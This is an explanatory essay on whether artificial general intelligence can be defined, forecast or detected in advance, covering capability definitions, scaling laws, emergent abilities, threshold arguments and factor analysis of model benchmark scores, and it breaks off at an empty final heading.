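# Can AGI be recognised in advance, or do capability thresholds emerge unforecastably?

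## What it means to recognise AGI in advance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all of them. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. People often confuse AGI with superintelligence, but breadth and level of ability are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

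Writers disagree about whether anyone could see AGI coming. Some hold that general intelligence is a bundle of separate traits that nobody designed as a whole, and conclude that AGI or superintelligence could arrive without a recognisable sign beforehand. Others reply that researchers can measure abilities, many of which rise together, and can forecast apparent jumps with the right method.

Recognising AGI in advance is part of some people's jobs. In December 2025 the US Congress enacted a defence law that sets up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon. The committee must assess where AI is heading and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the committee's task as forecasting AI development and planning for advanced systems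 such as AGI. If the committee predicts "AGI by 2030", people will need a way to tell in 2030 whether it was right.

Microsoft and OpenAI had the same difficulty in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, describes a provision that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. OpenAI's charter supplied a verbal definition. By 2023, according to documents that The Information reported on, the companies had instead agreed that AGI would exist when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026, in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) made its payments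 to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. The companies may well have had ordinary commercial reasons for dropping it, but they had already tried a verbal definition, a profit threshold and an expert panel.

### Defining, forecasting and detecting

The claim that nobody will see AGI coming may mean that nobody can define it, that nobody can forecast its date, or that nobody could detect it once it existed. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, seismologists can define an earthquake and detect one within seconds, but they cannot predict the date of the next one.

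In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left the Manhattan Project in no doubt that it had reached its goal. They expect no such clear sign of AGI, because they see no level of capability at which something observable happens. They use the launch of o3, an OpenAI model that could search the web and use tools as part of its reasoning, to test the common claim that people will know AGI when they see it. The economist Tyler Cowen thought o3 was AGI, while other observers found the improvement marginal.

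Forecasts also depend on how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave even odds that labour would be fully automated by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, yet a newspaper could report either as "when experts expect human-level AI". An AGI date is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the survey question.

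### What an observer would have to measure

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying this definition requires a list of the kinds of paid work, a weight for each, and evidence of how well machines and people do them under real conditions, including how much help the machines need. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that no laboratory can produce that evidence, because the definition describes the state of the world, not a property of the system. They give the example of medical research, where whether an AI system can outperform a human researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They think society should refuse, however capable the system is.

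A cognitive definition measures a system's abilities with tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth a tenth of the total score, and AI systems take adapted versions of the tests used for people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. A system could therefore score 90 percent and still retain nothing from one week to the next, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI because their definition requires 100 percent.

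Cognitive tests need a comparison group, and Google DeepMind alone has used two. Its earlier "Levels of AGI" scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises, sets the "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks and the "Superhuman" level above every human. In the company's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would rank a system against this sample on each of ten faculties, using tasks that its developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. A system could beat 60 percent of that sample at reasoning and still fall below the median of people whose jobs depend on reasoning.

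The observer must also decide what counts as the system. A language model on its own plays mediocre chess, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that one with internet access and permission to run code can download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They concede that the intelligence an observer attributes to a model then depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. They compare this to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because someone gave them a calculator.

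In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill scores are a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer who knows the task in advance can give a system any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training examples. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and has practised into new skills. If two systems each solve 80 of 100 unfamiliar puzzles, one after ten practice puzzles and the other after ten million, they get the same skill score but would be far apart on Chollet's measure. Applying his measure requires knowing what each system started with, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. This is hard for outsiders to find out, since developers often keep the inner workings of new systems to themselves. Chollet also describes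 general intelligence as a spectrum, so even with a perfect measurement, someone would still have to choose the point that counts as AGI.

Definitions of AGI based on economic value, cognitive profile or learning efficiency measure different things, so a system can qualify under one and not another. Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the several types of definition considered, the claim held only under one based on task performance. It did not hold under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and it could not be assessed under the economic one without data on machines replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise independently, so the individual results deserve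 less weight than the fact that they differ.

There is also a trade-off between how early an observer can apply a definition and how informative the result is. Hendrycks and colleagues can test a system as soon as it finishes training, but they state that their score does not directly predict automation or economic change. The charter's definition concerns economic change itself, so an observer can apply it only once firms have put the systems to work. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that one can meaningfully judge a system to be AGI only in retrospect, which follows if AGI matters only for its effects. The earlier, weaker evidence is still useful to someone who wants to know what a system could do if people let it.

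### How a neural network gets its abilities

Engineers usually build towards a design point, a specified target such as the load a bridge must carry. The makers of a language model instead choose an architecture (the arrangement of the network's calculations), a body of text, and a training objective, normally to predict the next word. The network starts as a mathematical function whose parameters are random numbers. A procedure called backpropagation then repeatedly adjusts those numbers to make the right next word more likely. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, stresses in an explainer that nobody types in facts such as "apples grow on trees" or rules about which verbs take an object. At the end of training, the developers have billions or trillions of random-looking numbers, and they learn what the model can do by trying it.

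Researchers know some things in advance. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Loss is the average error of the model's predictions, and a lower loss means the model gives more probability to the word that comes next. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates compute, model size or data to the loss or to a test score.

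An invented example shows how the pieces fit. A laboratory trains three models with 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP and measures losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. Each tenfold increase in compute has multiplied the loss by 0.9, so the laboratory fits the curve

loss = 3.00 × (compute / 10²⁰)^(−0.046)

and predicts a loss of 2.19 for a model with 10²³ FLOP. If the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right word, as is usual, the typical probability rises from about 5 percent in the smallest model to about 11 percent in the planned one. The laboratory also has a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In this case it is 100 sums with three-digit numbers, and an answer scores only if every digit is right. The three models get 0, 1 and 2 sums right. The fitted curve says 2.19 for the next model's loss, and says nothing about whether that model will get 3 sums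 right or 60.

Real models have behaved in roughly this way. CSET reports that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, and that performance on many kinds of task tends to improve as it falls. Progress on individual tasks is less smooth. Language models did badly at three-digit addition until they reached a certain scale, then their scores rose sharply.

### Before training, before release, after release

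Before a training run there is no model to test, so recognising AGI means predicting it from the planned compute, fitted scaling curves and the results of smaller models. A warning is most useful at this stage because the developer can still change the plan or prepare safeguards.

Between training and release, the developer can examine the finished system. Recognising AGI at this stage means detecting it in a system that already exists, so it happens "in advance" only from the public's point of view. Tests can generally show that an ability is present, but they cannot show that it is absent. CSET gives the example of a tester who fails to find a prompt by hand that defeats a model's safeguards, although an automated search may still find one.

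After release, many more people try the system, and some discover abilities it had all along. When users began asking models to "think step by step", the models became much better at mathematical tasks without further training. Slow evaluations also finish after release. CSET notes that researchers took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether such models helped people plan biological attacks (they did not seem to). Evidence about paid work comes later still, so someone using the charter's definition can predict AGI before release but can hardly confirm it then.

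### Two senses of "emergent"

Writers who doubt that anyone could forecast AGI often call its abilities emergent, a word with two meanings. The older one comes from the study of complex systems, where a property of the whole is emergent if nobody planned it and the individual parts do not reveal it. Examples are the behaviour of an ant colony and a market price that results from many separate trades. CSET says that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training procedure.

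The newer meaning of "emergent" concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by researchers mainly at Google, called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". CSET observes that this definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper's argument relies on both. In current use, an emergent ability is one that appears in larger models when extrapolation from smaller ones did not predict it. Researchers still dispute how many of the reported jumps are real and how many result from the scoring method.

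An ability can be emergent in the older sense and still be forecastable. No programmer wrote the grammar or facts that next-word prediction draws on, yet it improves along a curve that researchers can fit before they train the next model. Similarly, nobody designs the number of road accidents in a country, but insurers predict it well enough to set premiums. Abrupt changes can also be predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. The fact that nobody designed general intelligence therefore does not show that nobody will see it coming. Showing that would require evidence that the relevant abilities appear without measurable precursors.

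The lack of a design does make it hard to know what to test. CSET notes that nobody can predict capabilities that nobody thought to measure. A bridge inspector can check a bridge against its specification line by line, but a developer training a language model has a target for the loss and must decide separately whether to test for long-range planning, persuasion or hacking.

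## Deciding whether there is one thing to look for

Anyone who has to warn that AGI is near must first decide what counts as progress towards it. If general intelligence is a single property, like temperature, they need one good measure and can track it as it rises. If it is a bundle of separate traits, they need a list of the traits, a test for each, and a rule for how many are enough. People who doubt that AGI can be forecast often start from the bundle view.

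### Intelligence as a label for many traits

In *What is intelligent life?*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Aeon, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam argue that "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of independent traits. Human ancestors acquired those traits at different times. The last common ancestors of humans and chimpanzees, about 7 million years ago, could already use tools. Sharp stone tools followed about 3.4 million years ago, and hand-axes came with *Homo erectus*, from 1.8 million years ago. Some kind of speech appeared between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, and writing within the past 10,000 years.

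These traits now occur together in people, so a person who has one probably has the others. Someone who speaks in complex sentences can almost certainly plan dinner too. Desmond and Haslam warn that this inference fails outside our species, since a sea otter that uses tools may not be able to count. A chatbot's fluent conversation is likewise much weaker evidence that it can plan than a person's would be.

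The traits could still depend on a single underlying capacity, even though they appeared at different dates. A growing child can reach the light switch at one age and the top shelf at another, and both depend on height. An underlying capacity could have grown slowly in the same way, making speech possible long before writing. Distinguishing a shared capacity from independent traits takes statistical evidence on whether abilities rise together.

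Desmond and Haslam also argue that people are bad at recognising intelligence because they attribute it to anything that solves a problem in a way they did not expect. *Portia* spiders, for example, can plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it after losing sight of the target. This impresses people who thought spiders incapable of it, but as they learn more, they stop being surprised and put the behaviour down to evolutionary programming. Similarly, few people still regard chess as a mark of true intelligence now that computers beat grandmasters, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler described intelligence as "whatever machines haven't done yet".

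An observer who relies on impressions could therefore watch a machine acquire every trait on the list without ever feeling that AGI had arrived, because each achievement would stop seeming significant before the next one came. This is a weakness in human judgement, and it gives no reason to think the signs will be missing. The remedy is to write down the tests and pass marks beforehand, so that a pass still counts after people are no longer surprised by it.

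Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues for the bundle view by comparing animals. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium, he points out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla from least to most intelligent. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is dim in other ways. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also believes that every mind involves trade-offs, so specialised minds will always outperform a general-purpose one. He compares AI with industrial machines, which together outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at everything.

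The claim about trade-offs is more doubtful. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, answer it indirectly in an online supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not even play checkers. A variant of AlphaGo, a later program for the board game Go, broke previous records in chess, and the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games. In that case, the more general method beat the specialised ones at chess. Kelly concedes that he could be wrong and that someone might yet discover a universal measure of intelligence.

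The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the bundle view more exact in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when the range of goals and environments is wider. There are a great many of both, and they see no non-arbitrary way to list and weight them, so they consider any single score for general intelligence arbitrary.

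Which of two systems ranks higher can depend on how their abilities are weighted. Suppose system A scores 90 for reasoning and 30 for memory, while system B scores 60 for each. With equal weights the two systems tie at 60. If reasoning counts double, A leads by 70 to 60, and if memory counts double, B leads by 60 to 50. A new system with 95 for reasoning and 65 for memory would outrank both whatever the weights, because it is better at each ability. An observer can therefore sometimes be sure of progress without deciding on the weights.

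Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make. They do not think that one bizarre error disproves general intelligence, any more than optical illusions disprove it in humans, or that a high IQ score proves it. They also take up the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman may be caught off guard, because a system could surpass people at many tasks while still failing at some that any adult finds easy. Someone with too narrow an idea of intelligence could miss the signs of such a system. This is a reason to test for more things, but it assumes that such signs exist.

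### From a bundle to "no advance sign"

Set out in steps, the argument from the bundle view to unforecastability runs as follows:

1. General intelligence is a collection of separate traits, with no single property underneath.
2. Nobody designed the collection as a whole, so there is no design point against which to measure progress.
3. An observer could see AGI coming only by tracking a single property or by measuring progress towards a design point.
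4. Therefore AGI could arrive without a recognisable sign beforehand.

Desmond and Haslam assert the first claim, and their history of human evolution fits the second. They say a search for AGI "misses the point", because they think intelligence makes sense only in relation to human perceptions. But they do not draw the conclusion, and they say nothing about whether anyone could forecast a machine's abilities or see warning signs.

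The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that only a single property or a design point could serve as a sign. Road accidents can be forecast even though nobody designs them, and a forecast doesn't require a single property either. Doctors can treat frailty in old age as an accumulation of separate problems, such as weak grip, slow walking and weight loss, and use the total to judge who is likely to fall. An observer of AI can also track a list of traits one by one. The list may be wrong, and the traits may be hard to test, but those claims need their own evidence.

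Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the first claim. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they describe generality as real but a matter of degree. Humans have flown faster than a falcon and dived deeper than a whale in machines they designed, although evolution never selected them for either. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to an ability to learn about unfamiliar things, which they illustrate with two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each shop she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way to places she has never visited, avoid rush-hour traffic, and even plan the streets of another town.

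On this view, which is close to Chollet's, we should look at how well a system learns more than at how much it knows. Yudkowsky and Soares admit, however, that there is no mature theory of generality and that they cannot quantify the range of environments and challenges a formal definition would need. Someone who replaces the bundle view with theirs still has no ready-made way to measure generality.

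A single property could also arrive suddenly. If intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, researchers might find it in a single step and make enormous progress at once. The research group AI Impacts considers this argument weak in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), because people have invented many simple things and large jumps in technology are still rare. It had verified only around five cases in which one advance was worth more than about ten years of earlier progress. Still, people who think intelligence is one property can expect a surprise, as can people who think it is a bundle. For giving a warning, whether intelligence is one property or several matters less than how its parts depend on one another and whether anyone knows what those parts are.

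### Independent traits and traits that need one another

Suppose machines acquire five traits, one each in 2024, 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2031. If each trait alone lets machines take over a fifth of some body of work, their share rises in steps of 20 percentage points, from 20 percent in 2024 to 100 percent in 2031. But if every piece of the work requires all five traits, their share stays at zero until 2031 and then jumps to 100 percent. The bundle view is compatible with both the gradual rise and the sudden jump.

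Kelly expects the gradual outcome. He pictures many new kinds of mind spreading in different directions, "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". The economist Robin Hanson also leans towards this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general, and that most of the value lies in the more specific ones. If so, no single addition would matter much, and there would be no threshold to miss. Kapoor and Narayanan's denial that AGI is a milestone is consistent with this view.

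The recent history of AI offers some support. According to *Don't treat AI's skillset as static*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021 and could write only short pieces of working code. It became able to write code autonomously in 2025. By the time of the post, it was also solving old open problems in mathematics, though a year earlier it could only help with homework. These abilities arrived years apart, and people found uses for each without waiting for the rest.

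The gradual outcome would hold all the way to AGI only if each remaining trait, like the earlier ones, added something useful by itself and did not unlock the others. The traits would also have to keep arriving at different times, which would not happen if one change in training supplied several at once.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore (2011) argue for the abrupt outcome. They start from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. In their deliberately simple example, a system with all ten components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven can hardly do anything.

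Goertzel and Wigmore then add a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", which holds that for any given task, someone can build a simple program that does it better than a half-finished general system. A component that must cooperate with many others needs extra flexibility, so it is harder to build and may be worse at any one job than a component made for that job alone. If this is right, specialised programs will score best on tests of partial progress, and a project two-thirds of the way to AGI will look like a failure. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore advise developers not to worry much about impressive intermediate results. In a survey, Goertzel (2014) writes that tests for having reached human-level AGI may be relatively straightforward, while tests for partial progress remain controversial.

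This argument comes closest, of those considered here, to deriving "no advance sign" from a bundle, because it explains why an observer with a list of tests could still see no sign of AGI coming. Goertzel and Wigmore stress that they have proved nothing, and later systems fit their hypothesis poorly. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, yet it was useful to a great many people. That undermines the idea that an incomplete set of abilities will produce no visible progress. The ten abilities in that test may not be the components that matter for AGI, so the result does not rule out a further jump when the set is complete.

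AGI could still be forecast even if there were strong dependence among the traits. In the example where all the work requires all five traits, the machines' output gives no hint before 2031. But an observer who tested each trait separately would have found four in place by 2028 and could have warned that only one was missing. That warning would be impossible only if nobody had thought of the missing trait, or if nobody could test it until the other four were in place.

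### Chimpanzees, humans and the missing piece

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the missing trait may well be unknown. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another part of their online supplement, compares humans with chimpanzees. Both brains contain a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and humans have no special engineering module that explains why they reached the moon. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main anatomical difference is that they are three or four times larger. Although the human brain grew in small steps, a vast difference in achievement opened up quickly by the standards of evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as evidence of at least one threshold.

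They do not know what produced it. Their candidates include communication, abstract concepts, something no one has thought of yet, and a combination of factors that worked only once each was good enough. AI could have a similar gap. They suggest that poor long-term memory and an inability to keep learning may be holding current systems back, and that something might "click" once developers fix this. For all anyone knows, they write, any of a dozen factors could be what is missing. They also describe a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Such a loop could produce a threshold even if the comparison with chimpanzees fails.

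Their analogy for a threshold is nuclear fission. The reaction in a lump of uranium dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less than one further neutron, and grows rapidly if it leads to slightly more than one. A small, smooth increase in that average can therefore change the result completely.

The threshold in this analogy was predictable because physicists in the 1940s had a theory of the reaction and could count neutrons as they built up the pile. They could therefore work out roughly how much uranium would bring the number to one. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a similar understanding of human intelligence might let observers know what to look for. They expect a surprise because there is no such theory, and that reason applies whether or not intelligence is a bundle.

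They also say that thresholds matter little to their wider case, which requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. A threshold, if there is one, would affect how early people have to act. Refuting the argument about thresholds would therefore not refute their main claim about danger, and that claim, even if true, would not show that a threshold exists.

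AI Impacts objects to the comparison with chimpanzees because evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success. By that standard, humans may be no further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were ahead of other animals. Science and engineering were side effects, which can change abruptly even while the selected traits improve smoothly. AI developers select directly for useful work, so they would probably build the equivalent of a chimpanzee that does science badly before they built the equivalent of a human. AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success, since language let people share their innovations across a group.

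Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has similarly argued that evolution made a sudden advance because it was a poor optimiser in certain ways. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo grants that simple, powerful changes were probably available to evolution, but thinks human developers might not reliably find such changes early either, because people can take a long time to notice a big breakthrough. Less perceptive developers make a jump more likely, though one objector in the discussion finds this strange. The longer a simple improvement goes unnoticed, the better the rest of the system will be when someone adds it.

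A related analogy compares AI training to evolution. Evolution produced humans, who then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have supplied them, and some people expect AI training to produce something that outruns training in the same way. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, denies that human evolution is evidence for this. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* cautions both sides that being unusual in some trait does not show that the trait caused modern humans' rise. Wolves and chihuahuas differ in loyalty and harmlessness, but nobody thinks that a surplus of both in ancestral chihuahuas set off the change. Similarly, the human capacity to absorb knowledge from earlier generations may be partly a result of the change it is supposed to explain.

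Brain size is no better a guide to where a threshold might lie. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* puts GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4 at perhaps 1.8 trillion, though the second figure is an unofficial estimate. That is about a thousandfold increase, equivalent to five fourfold increases in a row, each as large as the step from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. None of them completed the set. Yudkowsky and Soares say the next one might, or that it might take a new architecture and another decade of science.

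The comparison with chimpanzees therefore shows that modest changes can lead to a large practical difference, at least when nobody is aiming at the result. It is a single case with several competing explanations, and we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to repeat the pattern.

AGI would arrive abruptly and unforeseen only if three conditions held. The traits would have to depend on one another so strongly that adding the last one transformed the whole. Observers would have to be ignorant of that trait or unable to test for it. Developers would also have to acquire it in roughly one step, without first producing poor versions that people could see. AI Impacts gives an economic reason to doubt this last condition. If guns became a hundred times more useful at a muzzle speed of 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the new gun would cost so much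 that buyers saw no sudden leap in value for money. Developers would likewise spend heavily on a missing piece of AGI if they knew what it was. Long-term memory is already on published lists of what AI lacks, so it is unlikely to come as a complete surprise. A piece that nobody has named is more likely to do so, but nobody can say how likely that is.

A runaway feedback loop could surprise even observers who know about it, because they may misjudge its strength. AI Impacts notes that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate the world, so the case that this one would do so depends on measuring its strength.

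### The same five traits under two rules

The five invented dates can also show how two people who agree on every fact can disagree about when to expect AGI. If 2024, 2025, 2026, 2028 and 2031 are median forecasts, each trait has an even chance of having arrived by its date. One person counts a system with any three of the five traits as AGI, while another requires all five.

Under the three-of-five rule, the forecast date for AGI is about 2026, the third date on the list. Under the all-five rule, the chance of AGI by 2031 is at most even, because the trait forecast to arrive last has only an even chance of being present by then. The chance is lower still if any of the other four could be delayed past 2031.

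To get complete numbers, suppose that each date follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years and that the traits arrive independently. The chance of AGI by each year is then:

| By | Any three traits | All five traits |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37% | under 1% |
| 2027 | 67% | under 1% |
| 2028 | 88% | 3% |
| 2031 | over 99% | 46% |
| 2033 | over 99% | 84% |

In 2028 one person would say that AGI had very probably arrived, and the other would put the chance at 3 percent. They agree about the five traits and disagree only about the rule, so more data about the traits would not resolve their disagreement. If the same delays affected every trait, so that all came early or late together, the dates at which the two people would give even odds that AGI had arrived would be exactly 2026 and 2031, still five years apart.

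Real forecasts have the same feature. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, covers the gap between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs and AI that could do all of them. Davidson measures the gap in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. He estimates a factor of between ten and a billion, with the most weight around ten thousand. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, the two thresholds would be four years apart at a factor of ten thousand, one year apart at the low extreme and nine years apart at the high extreme.

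The rule also affects how capable the first system to qualify will be. By 2031 the trait that arrived in 2024 has had seven years to improve. According to AI Impacts, the first machine to match people on every necessary skill is likely to be far better than people on some. For example, a car that is safe enough to drive alone might be much better than a human driver at noticing bicycles. Toner argues in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that AI abilities will stay extremely uneven. If so, someone who waits for all five traits will announce AGI late, when the system may already be well on the way to superintelligence. A person whose job is to warn others should prefer an earlier rule or report the traits separately.

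The arrival date of a single trait also depends on the standard used. The history in *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* would support dating coding to 2021 if short snippets count, and to 2025 if the system must work autonomously. If a forecaster leaves the standard vague, the date could shift by four years even if everyone agrees on what the systems did.

All these calculations assume that the list is complete. If AGI also requires an unlisted sixth trait with a median date of 2035 and the same spread, the chance of having the full set by 2031 falls from 46 percent to 1 percent. If the sixth trait's median date is 2027 instead, the chance falls only to 45 percent. Under a rule that requires every trait, an omission causes a large error only when the missing trait arrives late, and the forecast is then too early.

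Omissions have the opposite effect on a rule that requires any three traits, because an extra trait can only help reach that number. If a forecast of 2026 overlooked a trait that had arrived in 2023, counting it would move the arrival of the third trait to 2025, so the forecast would be a year too late.

A forecaster cannot predict when a trait that nobody has thought of will arrive, but can allow for the possibility that AGI requires one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AGI requires a trait that is not on the list and will not have arrived by 2031. The 46 percent then falls to 0.7 × 46, or about 32 percent. The 30 percent is a guess, and stating it lets other people substitute their own.

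A list can also include an unnecessary trait, which is the more dangerous mistake in a warning. If the trait with the 2031 date is unnecessary, the other four have a 38 percent chance of all being in place by 2028 and a 63 percent chance by 2029. The chance of AGI then reaches 50 percent between two and three years sooner than the observer expects. Someone waiting for the fifth trait would say AGI was still to come when it had already arrived. Schneider's warning applies here, because a list drawn from human abilities may include some that a strange intelligence doesn't need.

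## Testing whether abilities rise together

Tracking a list of traits is much easier if the traits rise together, because progress on the ones that are easy to test then gives some idea of the others. To test this, researchers collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculate how much of the variation a single dimension can explain. Psychologists developed the method to study people, and they have argued for over a century about what its results mean.

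### Correlated abilities in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary will probably also be better than average at remembering digits or mentally rotating shapes. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise in exact step, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one falls as the other rises. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that correlations across a wide range of tests average about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor, which is a single statistical dimension common to all the tests, accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variation in scores.

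Spearman thought this factor was a real property of the mind, a kind of mental energy. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the well-established statistical regularity from the theoretical possibility that a single capacity causes it. At least two other mechanisms would produce the same regularity from separate abilities.

Godfrey Thomson proposed one of them in 1916. Suppose that a mind contains 1,000 small elements whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and that each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 elements, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the human figure, although this imaginary mind has no general ability. If one test uses a fraction p of the elements and another uses a fraction q, the correlation is √(pq). A single common factor would produce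 the same pattern, so the correlations alone can't show which explanation is right.

The other mechanism is mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues adapted from the mathematics of ecosystems. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how, in their model, each ability grows partly by itself and partly with help from the others, as when language helps a child to think. With two abilities, growth stops when

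vocabulary = its own limit + m × reasoning

reasoning = its own limit + m × vocabulary

where m is the strength of the help. If m is 0.25, a person with limits of 8 for vocabulary and 4 for reasoning ends up with 9.6 and 6.4. Across many people whose two limits are unrelated and equally spread, the finished abilities correlate at 0.47, again without any common cause.

Some direct evidence supports mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, with two rounds of results about a year and a half apart for 566 of them. People who began with higher vocabulary scores gained more in reasoning, and people who began with higher reasoning scores gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, unlike the general-factor theory. *Mutualistic Coupling Between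 Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

So a general factor is compatible with the bundle view, but it removes much of the reason to expect a bundle to be unpredictable. Thomson's imaginary mind has 1,000 separate elements and nobody designed the whole, yet a person's score on one test still helps predict their score on the next.

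### Finding the shared dimension in a table of scores

Here are invented scores for six language models, three small and three large, on three benchmarks:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (small) | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B (small) | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| C (small) | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| D (large) | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| E (large) | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| F (large) | 80 | 70 | 60 |

Every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.79. Researchers use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Because the three benchmarks are equally correlated, the sum weights them equally and so ranks the models by their average score, which is 30 for each small model and 70 for each large one. This sum captures (1 + 2 × 0.79) / 3, or 86 percent, of the variation. The other 14 percent reflects each model's own pattern of strengths, such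 as D's lead in coding.

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis, but it separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation peculiar to each one, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. If a benchmark has oddly worded instructions that lower some models' scores, factor analysis can treat the effect as error, while principal component analysis mixes it in with ability. With either method, researchers often shuffle each column and repeat the calculation. They count a dimension as real only if it is larger than those from the shuffled tables.

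### Factor studies of language models

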